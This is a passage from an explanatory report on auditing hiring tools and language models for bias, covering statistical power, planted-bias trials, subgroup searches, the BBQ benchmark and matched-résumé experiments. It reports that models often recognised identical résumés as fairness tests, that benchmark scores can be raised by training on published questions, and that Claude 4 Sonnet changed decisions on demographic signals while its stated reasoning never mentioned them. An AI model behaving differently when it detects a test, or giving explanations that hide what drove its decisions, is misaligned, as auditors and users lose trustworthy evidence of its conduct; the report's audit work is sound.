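n = [1.379 + 0.588]² ÷ 0.01 = 387.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, an auditor needs 387 men and 387 women. Many jobs never attract that many applicants.

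| Applicants in each group | Chance of detecting 50% against 40% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 200 | 52% |
| 387 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With 30 applicants in each group, a tool with this bias passes about seven times in eight. A test with so few people would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if it were much larger, with the women's rate at about 17%.

Suppose the tool advances 15 of 30 men and 12 of 30 women. The z-score is 0.8, so the auditor reports "no significant disparity". But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 35 points lower for women to 15 points higher. The auditor could truthfully have reported that the sample was too small to rule out severe bias, which would have given the employer a very different impression.

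A pass with 30 applicants in each group is weak evidence that a tool is fair, because a fair tool passes about 95% of the time and the biased tool about 88%. If the two were equally likely before the audit, the chance that a tool that passes is fair is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.88), or 52%. With 387 in each group, the biased tool passes only 20% of the time, and the same calculation gives 83%.

*Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, The Bactra Review's review of an earlier book by Mayo, explains that severity is related to power but isn't the same thing. An auditor can calculate power before seeing any results, whereas severity depends on the result. With 387 applicants in each group, any observed gap of less than about seven points passes the z-test. If the observed gap is zero, the claim that the true gap is below ten points has passed a severe test, because a true gap of ten points would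 have produced a larger observed gap more than 99% of the time. If the observed rate for women is six points lower, that probability is 87%, and for the stronger claim that the true gap is below five points it is 39%. Both results pass the z-test, but the second does little to rule out a moderate bias.

A huge sample doesn't guarantee a severe test either. McCormack and Schwarz describe a New York audit that covered 10 million applications but left out almost 40 million more because the applicants' race was unknown. The sample was large enough that random variation could not obscure a meaningful gap within it, but the audit could still miss a disparity among the excluded applications.

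### When the auditor can choose the data

Power calculations assume that the auditor runs the test once, on data chosen in advance. Suppose an employer has five quarters of records, each with 387 men and 387 women, and a tool that advances 50% of the men and 40% of the women. A test on one quarter's records has 80% power to detect this gap, so the tool has a 20% chance of passing. If the auditor can test all five quarters and publish the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 67%.

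Mayo compares this sort of selection to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, then paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of bullet holes. In a real case, more than 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for clinical trials at Duke University that used a model meant to match cancer patients with the right chemotherapy. A student later revealed that the developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another center applied the method and kept the test data separate, its predictions were no better than chance.

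Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much the way data are collected affects the strength of the evidence. Mayo is replying to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who favor Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. On that approach, deciding to collect data until a particular result appears doesn't change the strength of the evidence. Mayo thinks it does, because such a procedure could easily have produced the same conclusion when it was false. On either view, an auditor who hides the data from four quarters out of five has withheld evidence, but the two sides would disagree about an auditor who tests the records every month, stops at the first pass and publishes everything collected up to then.

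### Planting a known bias

An auditor can measure what an audit can find by trying it on a tool with a known bias. Mayo explains the logic with three scales. After a trip to Britain, all three showed that she had gained at least four pounds. All three had also registered three extra pounds when she held three copies of her one-pound book. It would be an absurd coincidence if the scales were accurate for the books but all wrong about her own weight.

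An auditor could check whether a hiring audit detects bias by planting some in the records of a tool that advances half of each group. The auditor draws 30 men and 30 women at random, changes each woman's acceptance to a rejection with a probability of one in five, and runs the usual z-test. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test would flag the planted bias about 120 times. Without the planted bias, it would raise about 50 false alarms. These rates are so close that a pass is weak evidence that the tool is unbiased.

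The auditor should also plant a bias where it would be hard to find, for example in only one of an employer's ten jobs. This would show, before anyone relied on the audit, whether pooling the jobs hides the bias. A planted bias would have exposed the New York audits that used random numbers instead of the tool's scores, because it would not have changed their ratios.

The Northeastern University team that audited pymetrics did something similar when it tried and failed to get a biased model past the company's own check. But a planted-bias trial shows only that the audit can find biases like the planted one, so an audit that detects a penalty on women's names might still miss a penalty on career breaks.

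### The two designs side by side

Most audits mix features of both designs. The table compares the typical form of each, and its pass/fail column is based mainly on New York's required audit.

| Feature | Pass/fail audit | Failure-finding test |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | The rule or contract sets it, and it is the same for every tool | The tester picks it for this tool, or searches for it |
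| Data | Records that the employer or vendor supplies | Inputs that the tester creates or alters, or records that the tester searches |
| Groups | A fixed list, such as sex and race | Any group that the tester suspects or the search turns up |
| Cutoff | A standard one, such as the median score | Ideally the one the employer uses |
| Plan fixed beforehand | Yes for the formula, often no for the data | Possible for a single suspicion, but a search needs a second test on new data |
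| Trial on a planted bias | New York doesn't require one | Needed to show how much a clean result is worth |
| After a failure | The employer publishes it, or the vendor changes the tool until it passes | The tester looks for the cause and repeats the test, and the vendor fixes the flaw |

The choice of data is probably the most important difference. An auditor limited to a client's records can find only the disparities those records reveal, whereas a tester who controls the inputs can create the situation in which a suspected flaw would appear. The response to a failure matters almost as much, because a vendor who adjusts a model until it passes needs new data, and preferably a different test, to find out whether the tool has improved.

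Critics of the pass/fail design sometimes overlook the advantage of a fixed plan. Without one, a tester can look through the results, pick out any cluster of rejections and present it as evidence of bias, even if it arose by chance.

### A stability audit of personality scores

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) designed a test that the random screener would fail immediately. They examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate applicants' personalities from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Both score applicants on the four DiSC traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), although DiSC's own website advises against using it to screen job applicants. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists have studied much more thoroughly.

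The researchers based their hypotheses on how the vendors' products work. Both products let employers compare one candidate's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score, or a score from March with one from July. Such comparisons make sense only if the source, file format and date have little effect on a person's score. The researchers collected résumés from 89 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, and LinkedIn profiles from 92. They then changed one feature at a time and compared the results.

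They measured stability mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put people in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They took their pass marks from a standard for tests used in decisions about individuals, which sets 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as desirable. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest correlation among the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
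|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | −0.31–0.30 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| The same résumé a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| The person's LinkedIn profile 7–10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

Crystal's steadiness score roughly doubled for two people and roughly halved for two others when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text. Yet the median scores barely moved. In every run, Crystal's median was 5 for dominance and 10 for influence. Individuals changed rank while the overall distribution stayed the same, so an auditor who compared only group averages could easily have missed the problem.

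The researchers also traced one failure to the way Humantic AI linked email addresses to LinkedIn profiles. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link and an email address, the system took its information from LinkedIn and stored the connection. After that, a PDF containing only the email address produced the same personality profile. In one case, the system linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

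Some of these results are stronger than others. People edit their LinkedIn profiles over seven months, so a changed score might reflect changed information. The résumé-to-LinkedIn range for Humantic AI comes from only 27 people, because the others had mentioned LinkedIn in their résumés. Several of that product's comparisons also used scores produced about four months apart. Crystal's sensitivity to file format is harder to attribute to limitations like these. The researchers ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021, so the results may not describe the current products.

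Humantic AI's pass on file format can't be compared directly with Crystal's failure, because the researchers compared PDFs with Word files for Humantic AI but with plain text for Crystal. Rhea and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. A tool that ranked applicants by surname length would be perfectly stable but useless for hiring.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

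Testers who don't know which group a model may treat unfairly can search for one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why this is necessary with the example of a model that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all white men and black women. If the four groups are the same size, the model accepts half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people. Every impact ratio by sex or race alone is then 1, which hides the rejection of every black woman and every white man.

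New York's tables combine race with sex, so they would reveal the pattern in this example, but not a similar one involving age or disability. Listing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 1,024 groups, and including groups defined by only some of the traits, such as women over 40 of any race, brings the total to 59,048.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning, and that no fast method is likely to work in every case. But ordinary learning algorithms often do well on such problems in practice, and auditors can use them for the search:

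1. Record each applicant's protected traits and the tool's decision.
2. Train a simple model to predict the decision from those traits alone.
3. Treat the people it predicts the tool will reject as a possible disadvantaged group.
4. Calculate the gap between that group's acceptance rate and everyone's, and multiply it by the group's share of the population.

In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 points below the average, so the measure is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size keeps the search from flagging tiny groups whose low rates are due to chance. But if a tool rejected every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the measure would be only 0.005.

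Kearns and colleagues also built the search into training, as a game in which one algorithm looks for the worst-treated group and another adjusts the model in response. They tested it by predicting which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, and searched for unfairly treated groups across 18 measures, mostly related to race. The resulting models were reasonably accurate and fairer to the groups the method could find, but the researchers trained and tested them on the same communities. Later experiments by the same team found that common methods for making models fair often equalized results for broad groups but left substantial gaps for groups defined by combinations of traits, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field.

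Kearns and colleagues observe that an audit free to search every possible group can fail any imperfect model, because the model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore restrict the search to groups that a simple rule can define. An auditor can also search for a suspect group in one half of the data, then use the other half to test whether the tool is unfair to that group.

Another safeguard is to repeat the search on data that contain no real pattern. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher C. S. Peirce tested a formula this way that supposedly linked the density of elements to their atomic weights. Mayo recounts how Peirce randomly paired densities with the weights of the wrong elements and found about as many matches as before. An auditor can likewise shuffle applicants' race and sex and rerun the search. If the shuffled data produce gaps as wide as the original ones,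 the original gaps are not evidence of bias.

### An atlas of biased choices

The broadest recent search concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking appointments for a user. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to look beyond the hiring and criminal justice decisions that most bias research covers. They paired each of 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government classification of how people spend their days, with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 combinations.

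For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers then had the model play 20 characters from each group, each with a name, background and preferences, and choose an option as each character. They kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed at the 5% significance level. If not, the model could write a new scenario for the same combination up to three times.

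The search produced 506 cases. In one, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking preprinted ones. In another, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, so the model portrayed the group as far more uniform than real people are.

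With up to four attempts per combination and no correction for repeated tries, chance alone could have produced roughly 150 cases. Most of the 506 must therefore reflect something real about the model's behavior, though any single case might not. Alexander and colleagues also reran 306 cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time. But these models received the same characters, and new characters would make a more severe test. If the descriptions of non-binary characters already hinted at a liking for privacy, the results from all three models might simply reflect those descriptions.

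The researchers acknowledge that they looked for failures and kept only the scenarios that produced them, so the atlas doesn't show how common such biases are. The characters are also imaginary, so the results don't establish how an agent would treat a real user or job applicant.

When a search finds hundreds of failures, someone has to decide which ones matter. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to compare pairs of cases and choose the one that more deserved review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 53% of the time, slightly more than chance. Still, their 8,010 choices together identified 70 cases as clearly higher or lower priority, while random choices would have identified about 17. People tended to choose cases with high stakes and cases with unanimous groups. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology.

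A crowd can notice harms that a fixed list would leave out, but some participants dismissed a bias because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the model had made women look fearful, while another thought the behavior suited women. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and the name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306.

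### Fixed benchmarks for language models

Developers of language models also use tests that resemble pass/fail audits. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *BBQ*, a guide to the test in the UK government's library of AI evaluations, includes a sample question that asks whether the grandfather or the grandson in a passage was uncomfortable using a phone. The passage doesn't give enough information, so the correct answer is "Can't be determined". Other passages do contain the answer, so a model can't get full marks by always declining to choose.

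GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, answered 76.6% of 3,680 questions correctly in July 2025, according to the guide. Accuracy is an imprecise measure of bias, because a model that always blames the grandfather can have the same score as one that guesses between the two men. To tell them apart, testers have to count how many of the wrong answers follow the stereotype.

BBQ remains a standard part of system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic included it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September.

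A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate better models from worse ones. If one model answers 99.0% of the 3,680 questions correctly and another 99.3%, they differ by only 11 answers, which chance or a few badly written questions could explain. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on the published questions, or on similar ones, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In its September card, Anthropic classed the result of a different test, on running online influence campaigns, as inconclusive partly because the test appeared saturated. The same caution would make sense for any bias benchmark on which nearly every new model does well.

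BBQ also tests a narrow kind of behavior. Alexander and colleagues review research which found that models trained to express neutral views could still associate dialects and names with stereotypes, and that a model with little explicit bias could still act in biased ways. A model can learn that "Can't be determined" is the right reply to a question about grandfathers and phones. In the atlas, each character had to pick one of two actions, and neither looked like the unprejudiced choice. A high BBQ score is reasonable evidence that a model won't state a stereotype as fact when answering this sort of question, but much weaker evidence that it will make the same decisions for everyone. Running both tests on the same models would show how much the results can differ.

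### When a pass/fail audit is the better choice

Pass/fail audits are cheap, and anyone with the same counts can repeat them. By contrast, Rhea and colleagues took nearly ten months to examine two products and spent about $3,000 on subscriptions, not counting their own time. No regulator could do that for every hiring tool in a large city. Another advantage, which Kearns and colleagues acknowledge, is that an auditor can calculate simple group statistics without making assumptions about the underlying population.

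Fixed tests also let a regulator compare employers and see whether a disparity is growing. The failures in the atlas can't be used this way, because a model with 506 known cases might be less biased than one nobody has searched.

The most serious argument against making many comparisons per tool is that they can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 tools, of which 100 advance 50% of men and 40% of women and the rest are fair. With 387 applicants in each group, a single z-test on each tool would flag about 80 of the biased tools and 45 of the fair ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be right. If the regulator instead made 20 independent comparisons per tool without correcting for the number of comparisons, it would flag about 580 fair tools. Only about one flag in seven would be right, and investigators would spend most of their time on employers whose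 tools were fair.

These advantages are decisive for routine monitoring of tools already in use, if the samples are large enough and somebody else has checked that the tools work. They matter much less to an employer deciding whether to buy a particular tool, or to a developer deciding whether to release one. A missed flaw could then affect thousands of people, while a false alarm might add only a few weeks of testing. The buyer or developer should look for failures first, paying particular attention to the vendor's most important claims.

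The two designs also work well in sequence. A search might suggest that a screener marks down women over 50 who apply for technical jobs. An auditor can then write down that one hypothesis, calculate how many applicants the test needs, and run it on records not used in the search. If the test confirms the disparity, the regulator can add the comparison to the yearly audit. It will be useful there until vendors learn to build tools that pass it.

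## Testing hiring models with matched applications

Economists tested employers for discrimination with invented applications long before anyone used the method on software. A matched-application test has five steps:

1. Write a résumé that suits a particular job and doesn't reveal the applicant's race or sex.
2. Make a version for each group by changing one signal, usually the name.
3. Submit every version to the same employer or tool under the same conditions.
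4. Compare the outcomes within each pair.
5. Repeat with many résumés and names, and test whether the differences favor one group more often than chance would.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), for example, used the 100 most popular names in each of four groups. The same résumé might carry the name Todd Koch in one version and Darius Branch in another. The study also used a subtler signal, an award or organizational role that hinted at the applicant's group.

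If a tool advances both versions of a résumé, or rejects both, the pair gives no sign of bias. Only the split pairs matter. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version advances, and c the number in which only the second group's version does. The usual significance test, McNemar's test, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

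Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether to call each applicant. It chose only the white-named applicant in 381 pairs and only the black-named applicant in 527, so

χ² = (146 − 1)² ÷ 908 = 23.2.

The model favored black names by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who ignored the pairing and ran the ordinary z-test would get a z of about 1.3 and report no significant difference. Pairing removes the variation between résumés, which usually affects the decision far more than the name does.

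### From employers to language models

The best-known field experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base of 6.5% for Black-sounding names, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.67.

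Kline, Rose and Walters used the method on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. A distinctively black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from the same experiment, after adjustment for employer and occupation.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) stresses that the firms in this experiment differed widely. An applicant who faced discrimination at one firm might therefore be treated better at the next. This would be less likely if most firms screened applicants with the same few language models.

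Field experiments test real decisions, but they are slow, and even 83,000 applications average fewer than 800 per firm. A language model can assess that many résumés in minutes. But the tester has to write the instructions in the employer's place, and they may not resemble any real company's.

The first large tests on language models, around 2024, gave mixed results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to job ads. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models favored female names in only 11.1% of cases. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and sex, with a modest preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that in another study,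 JobFair, seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

### Adding a realistic employer

Some early studies also found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like real hiring. They changed the names on 111 real IT résumés and averaged the results over four anti-bias instructions.

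With a bare prompt, four open models had racial gaps of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of black applicants. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the scenarios, gaps reached 12 points, and every gap favored black applicants over white ones or women over men.

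The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which suggests that this language wasn't the cause. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Small changes to a prompt could therefore create or remove a bias, and nobody could have predicted which ones would.

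The models' explanations would not have helped a recruiter detect the bias. In one biased scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but the researchers had used unrelated texts to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race, and neutralizing it removed most of the gap. This is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race. The same technique kept gaps below 2.5 points in every scenario, but it requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a commercial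 model doesn't have.

The experiment still did not fully reproduce real hiring, since the prompts generally had no detailed job description. But the bare prompt was clearly not a demanding test, because models that passed it later showed large gaps.

### Results on newer models

Gao and colleagues used a simple yes-or-no prompt but tested many more models and jobs. They ran 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job ads, with four matched pairs for each ad. The table shows eight of the models. Positive gaps favor white or male applicants, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

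| Model | Released | Callback rate (race test) | White minus black, points | Male minus female, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
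| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favored white applicants or men. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods improved, back toward it. OpenAI's three models in the table fit this account, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 don't. Both date from 2026 and still favor black names. The claim of a reversal also rests on a single model from 2023.

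A pass/fail audit would miss most of these gaps. GPT-3.5 favored white names in 953 of its 1,396 split pairs, yet its impact ratio for black applicants is about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku's ratio for men, about 0.79, is the only one in the study below 0.8. A high ratio is little defense against a disparate treatment claim, because the applicants in each pair differed only in name.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, including the one in hiring where the models rated black names 0.047 points higher than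 white names.

After adding 12,000 ranked applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in hiring, but not in lending or triage. Their hiring results are also compatible with a gap like those in Gao's table. Qwen3.5 was in both studies, and its ratings leaned slightly toward black names in the second.

Age may now be a bigger problem than race or sex. Bone and colleagues had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, while varying one candidate's name and graduation date. The models tended to prefer black, female and younger candidates. The largest and most consistent effect was the penalty for being over 45 rather than under 35, which ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points across models.

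Bone's group also tested an earlier version of each model, from before its developers trained it to follow instructions. This training made models better at picking candidates whose skills and experience matched the job, but in eight of the ten it also increased the penalty on older candidates. Among older candidates, 20.1% were usually rejected by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of younger candidates. New York's required audit would miss this age gap because it covers only race and sex.

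Age is harder to vary on its own than a name. If a 50-year-old and a 30-year-old have the same work history, the older one has either progressed more slowly or left something out, and a model might respond to that rather than to age.

### Why the results conflict

Results differ partly because the tests give models different tasks. Most yes-or-no tests since 2024 have favored women, but Keita and colleagues found that men were favored when they asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. They used 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups, and ran every model both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The men's versions received estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role.

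Part of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had deliberately described men and women differently, for example calling a man a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they swapped the descriptions to separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. For DeepSeek in the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.5% and the masculine wording raised it by another 1.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, the masculine wording raised it by 1.0% and the name had no significant effect.

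GPT-4o-mini's results are therefore consistent. It called women back slightly more often in Gao's test, and its higher salaries for men came from the descriptions. DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. A version of it called women back more often, but a man's name still raised its salary estimates. The two studies may have used different versions, or the model may have learned both that employers should welcome women and that employers pay women less.

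The format of the question can matter too. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favored minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and didn't find it. They also found that ranking résumés that differ only in name is a useless test. The models ranked four such résumés equal every time, but they also ranked résumés equal when the only difference was a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties were not evidence of fairness.

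When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of the groups of identical résumés as tests of fairness or bias. The figure was 2% when the researchers mixed in résumés of different quality to hide the comparison. To measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, testers should therefore show it one résumé at a time or disguise the comparison.

A candidate's position in the list had about as much effect as any demographic signal in the study. The first candidate gained 0.11 places, so testers have to rotate the order. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, black names at first appeared to score 0.4 points lower than white ones because the schedule had accidentally put black names on weaker résumés. The gap disappeared once every résumé carried names from each group equally often.

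Results can also conflict because tests use different signals of an applicant's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the direction of the bias could depend on the signal. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, left out names and made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore, varying details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could still infer the applicants' ethnicity and sex, and they favored details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Hiding names from a model may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

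Some disagreements between studies remain unexplained. JobFair found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry tested, but Gao's study found that it favored them. The two studies used different prompts, résumés and jobs, and perhaps different versions of the model.

### Testing applicant-tracking systems

Employers rarely use a language model alone. They usually have an applicant-tracking system, which stores applications and may score or rank them. Two papers from August 2026 adapt matched tests to these systems.

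*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method developed mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model writes neutral résumés, then rewrites them to suggest, for example, an older woman who lives far from the job. An embedding model ranks the résumés by their similarity to the job description. The team tried this on five jobs with 100 candidates each, using one neutral version and nine altered ones.

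Each of the ten versions was checked on nine measures, making 90 checks in all. Eighty-six passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Average scores moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the typical candidate moved four or five places in a list of 100, and between 8% and 16% of the original top ten fell out of the top ten. An audit of average scores alone would have missed these changes in rank.

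It isn't clear how much of the movement was due to bias. Most altered versions changed several traits at once, and none changed only the wording for comparison, so rewording alone could have caused some of the movement.

The design can also miss a penalty applied equally to a whole group, because the team ranked each version only against candidates with the same alterations. If a system took 0.015 points off every older woman's score, their order would stay the same, so the ranking measures would not change. The change in average score would also be within the 0.02 that the team allows. But in a real list that included men and younger women, the penalty could move each older woman down several places.

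Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses existing records instead of invented résumés. The method changes a person's sex, race and age to those of the favored group, scores the record again and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tested it on two models trained for the purpose. The first, a stand-in for a hiring tool, used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The second used criminal justice records.

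In the census data, 8.0% of decisions changed, but only 0.9% changed from rejection to acceptance, so in most of these cases the person's traits had helped them. Reviewers who started with the largest score changes would find half of the wrongly rejected people after checking 1% of decisions. If they chose cases by group, they would have to check 32%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the same calculation also defines who was wrongly rejected.

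An auditor still has to decide how large a score change should trigger a review. Barach reports that a threshold tuned on one set of data "transferred poorly" to another, but gives no figures. The result is plausible because a score change affects a decision only if it moves the applicant across the cutoff. A four-point penalty will change many decisions if most of an employer's applicants score within five points of the cutoff, but very few if most are 20 points away. Barach therefore recommends setting the threshold separately for each employer, using a sample of that employer's decisions.

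### Passing the matched test and failing the four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool for hiring warehouse supervisors ignores names, advances everyone who has a forklift certificate and rejects everyone else. An auditor writes 500 résumés, half of them with the certificate, and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The tool gives both versions of every résumé the same result.

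Then 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Of these, 600 men and 420 women have the certificate.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched résumés | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Real applicants | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 |

The tool passes the matched test perfectly because it treats a man and a woman with the same résumé alike. It fails the four-fifths rule because fewer women meet its forklift requirement, and with z at about 8, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The requirement may be lawful if the supervisors have to drive forklifts, but if they don't, it is the kind of barrier at issue in *Griggs*.

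Testing more matched pairs that differ only in name would never reveal the problem. The auditor could instead vary the certificate and would find that it changed every decision, but would still need data on real applicants to learn how many more men than women have one.

Barach's census experiment shows the same effect in real data. The original model had an impact ratio of 0.078 for women. After Barach corrected every decision that depended on sex, race or age, the ratio rose only to 0.449, because education, working hours and type of employer also differed between men and women. The pymetrics models are probably another example, since they didn't use race or sex as inputs but still had adverse impact for dozens of positions.

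*PopResume* (2026) introduces a large set of résumés that reflects the US population and proposes using it to separate the two problems. An auditor can use the résumés to estimate how much of a disparity comes from job-related qualifications and how much from stand-ins for race or sex, such as names and addresses. The auditor still has to decide which qualifications the job requires.

### What names and invented résumés leave out

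A name signals more than race and sex. Keita and colleagues note that people also infer education, income and citizenship from it. First names go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest age as well. If the black and white names in a test also suggest different social classes, the test will mix the effects of race and class. Using many names reduces the influence of any single one, but it doesn't help if the black names as a group suggest a different class from the white names.

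Models can also miss the intended signal. Keita's team asked four models to identify the group that each version represented, using the name and details such as memberships. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native American applicants and 8% for white applicants. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A test that pairs black and white versions may therefore compare an applicant whose race is obvious to the model with one whose race is not.

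Invented résumés are also tidier than real ones. Bone's group generated short profiles from typical job titles, skills and degrees, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 profiles for hiring. Real applicants have odd job titles, career breaks and uneven writing, and some of these vary by sex, class or age. A model might penalize applicants for these traits, and a test using clean, identical résumés would not detect it.

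The most important limit is researchers' lack of access to the systems employers use. Barach couldn't test any vendor's system, and ManpowerGroup's example doesn't describe a system in actual use. In the language model studies, the researchers wrote their own prompts. Given how much a few lines about Meta changed the results in 2025, we can learn little about a vendor's product built on GPT-4o by testing GPT-4o itself. Outsiders can send invented applications to real employers, as Kline and colleagues did, but they usually can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected them.

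Before switching a tool on, an employer can run matched résumés through the real system, with its own job ads, instructions and cutoff. It can then check the selection rates of its actual applicants.

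## How lenders measure disparities without knowing applicants' race

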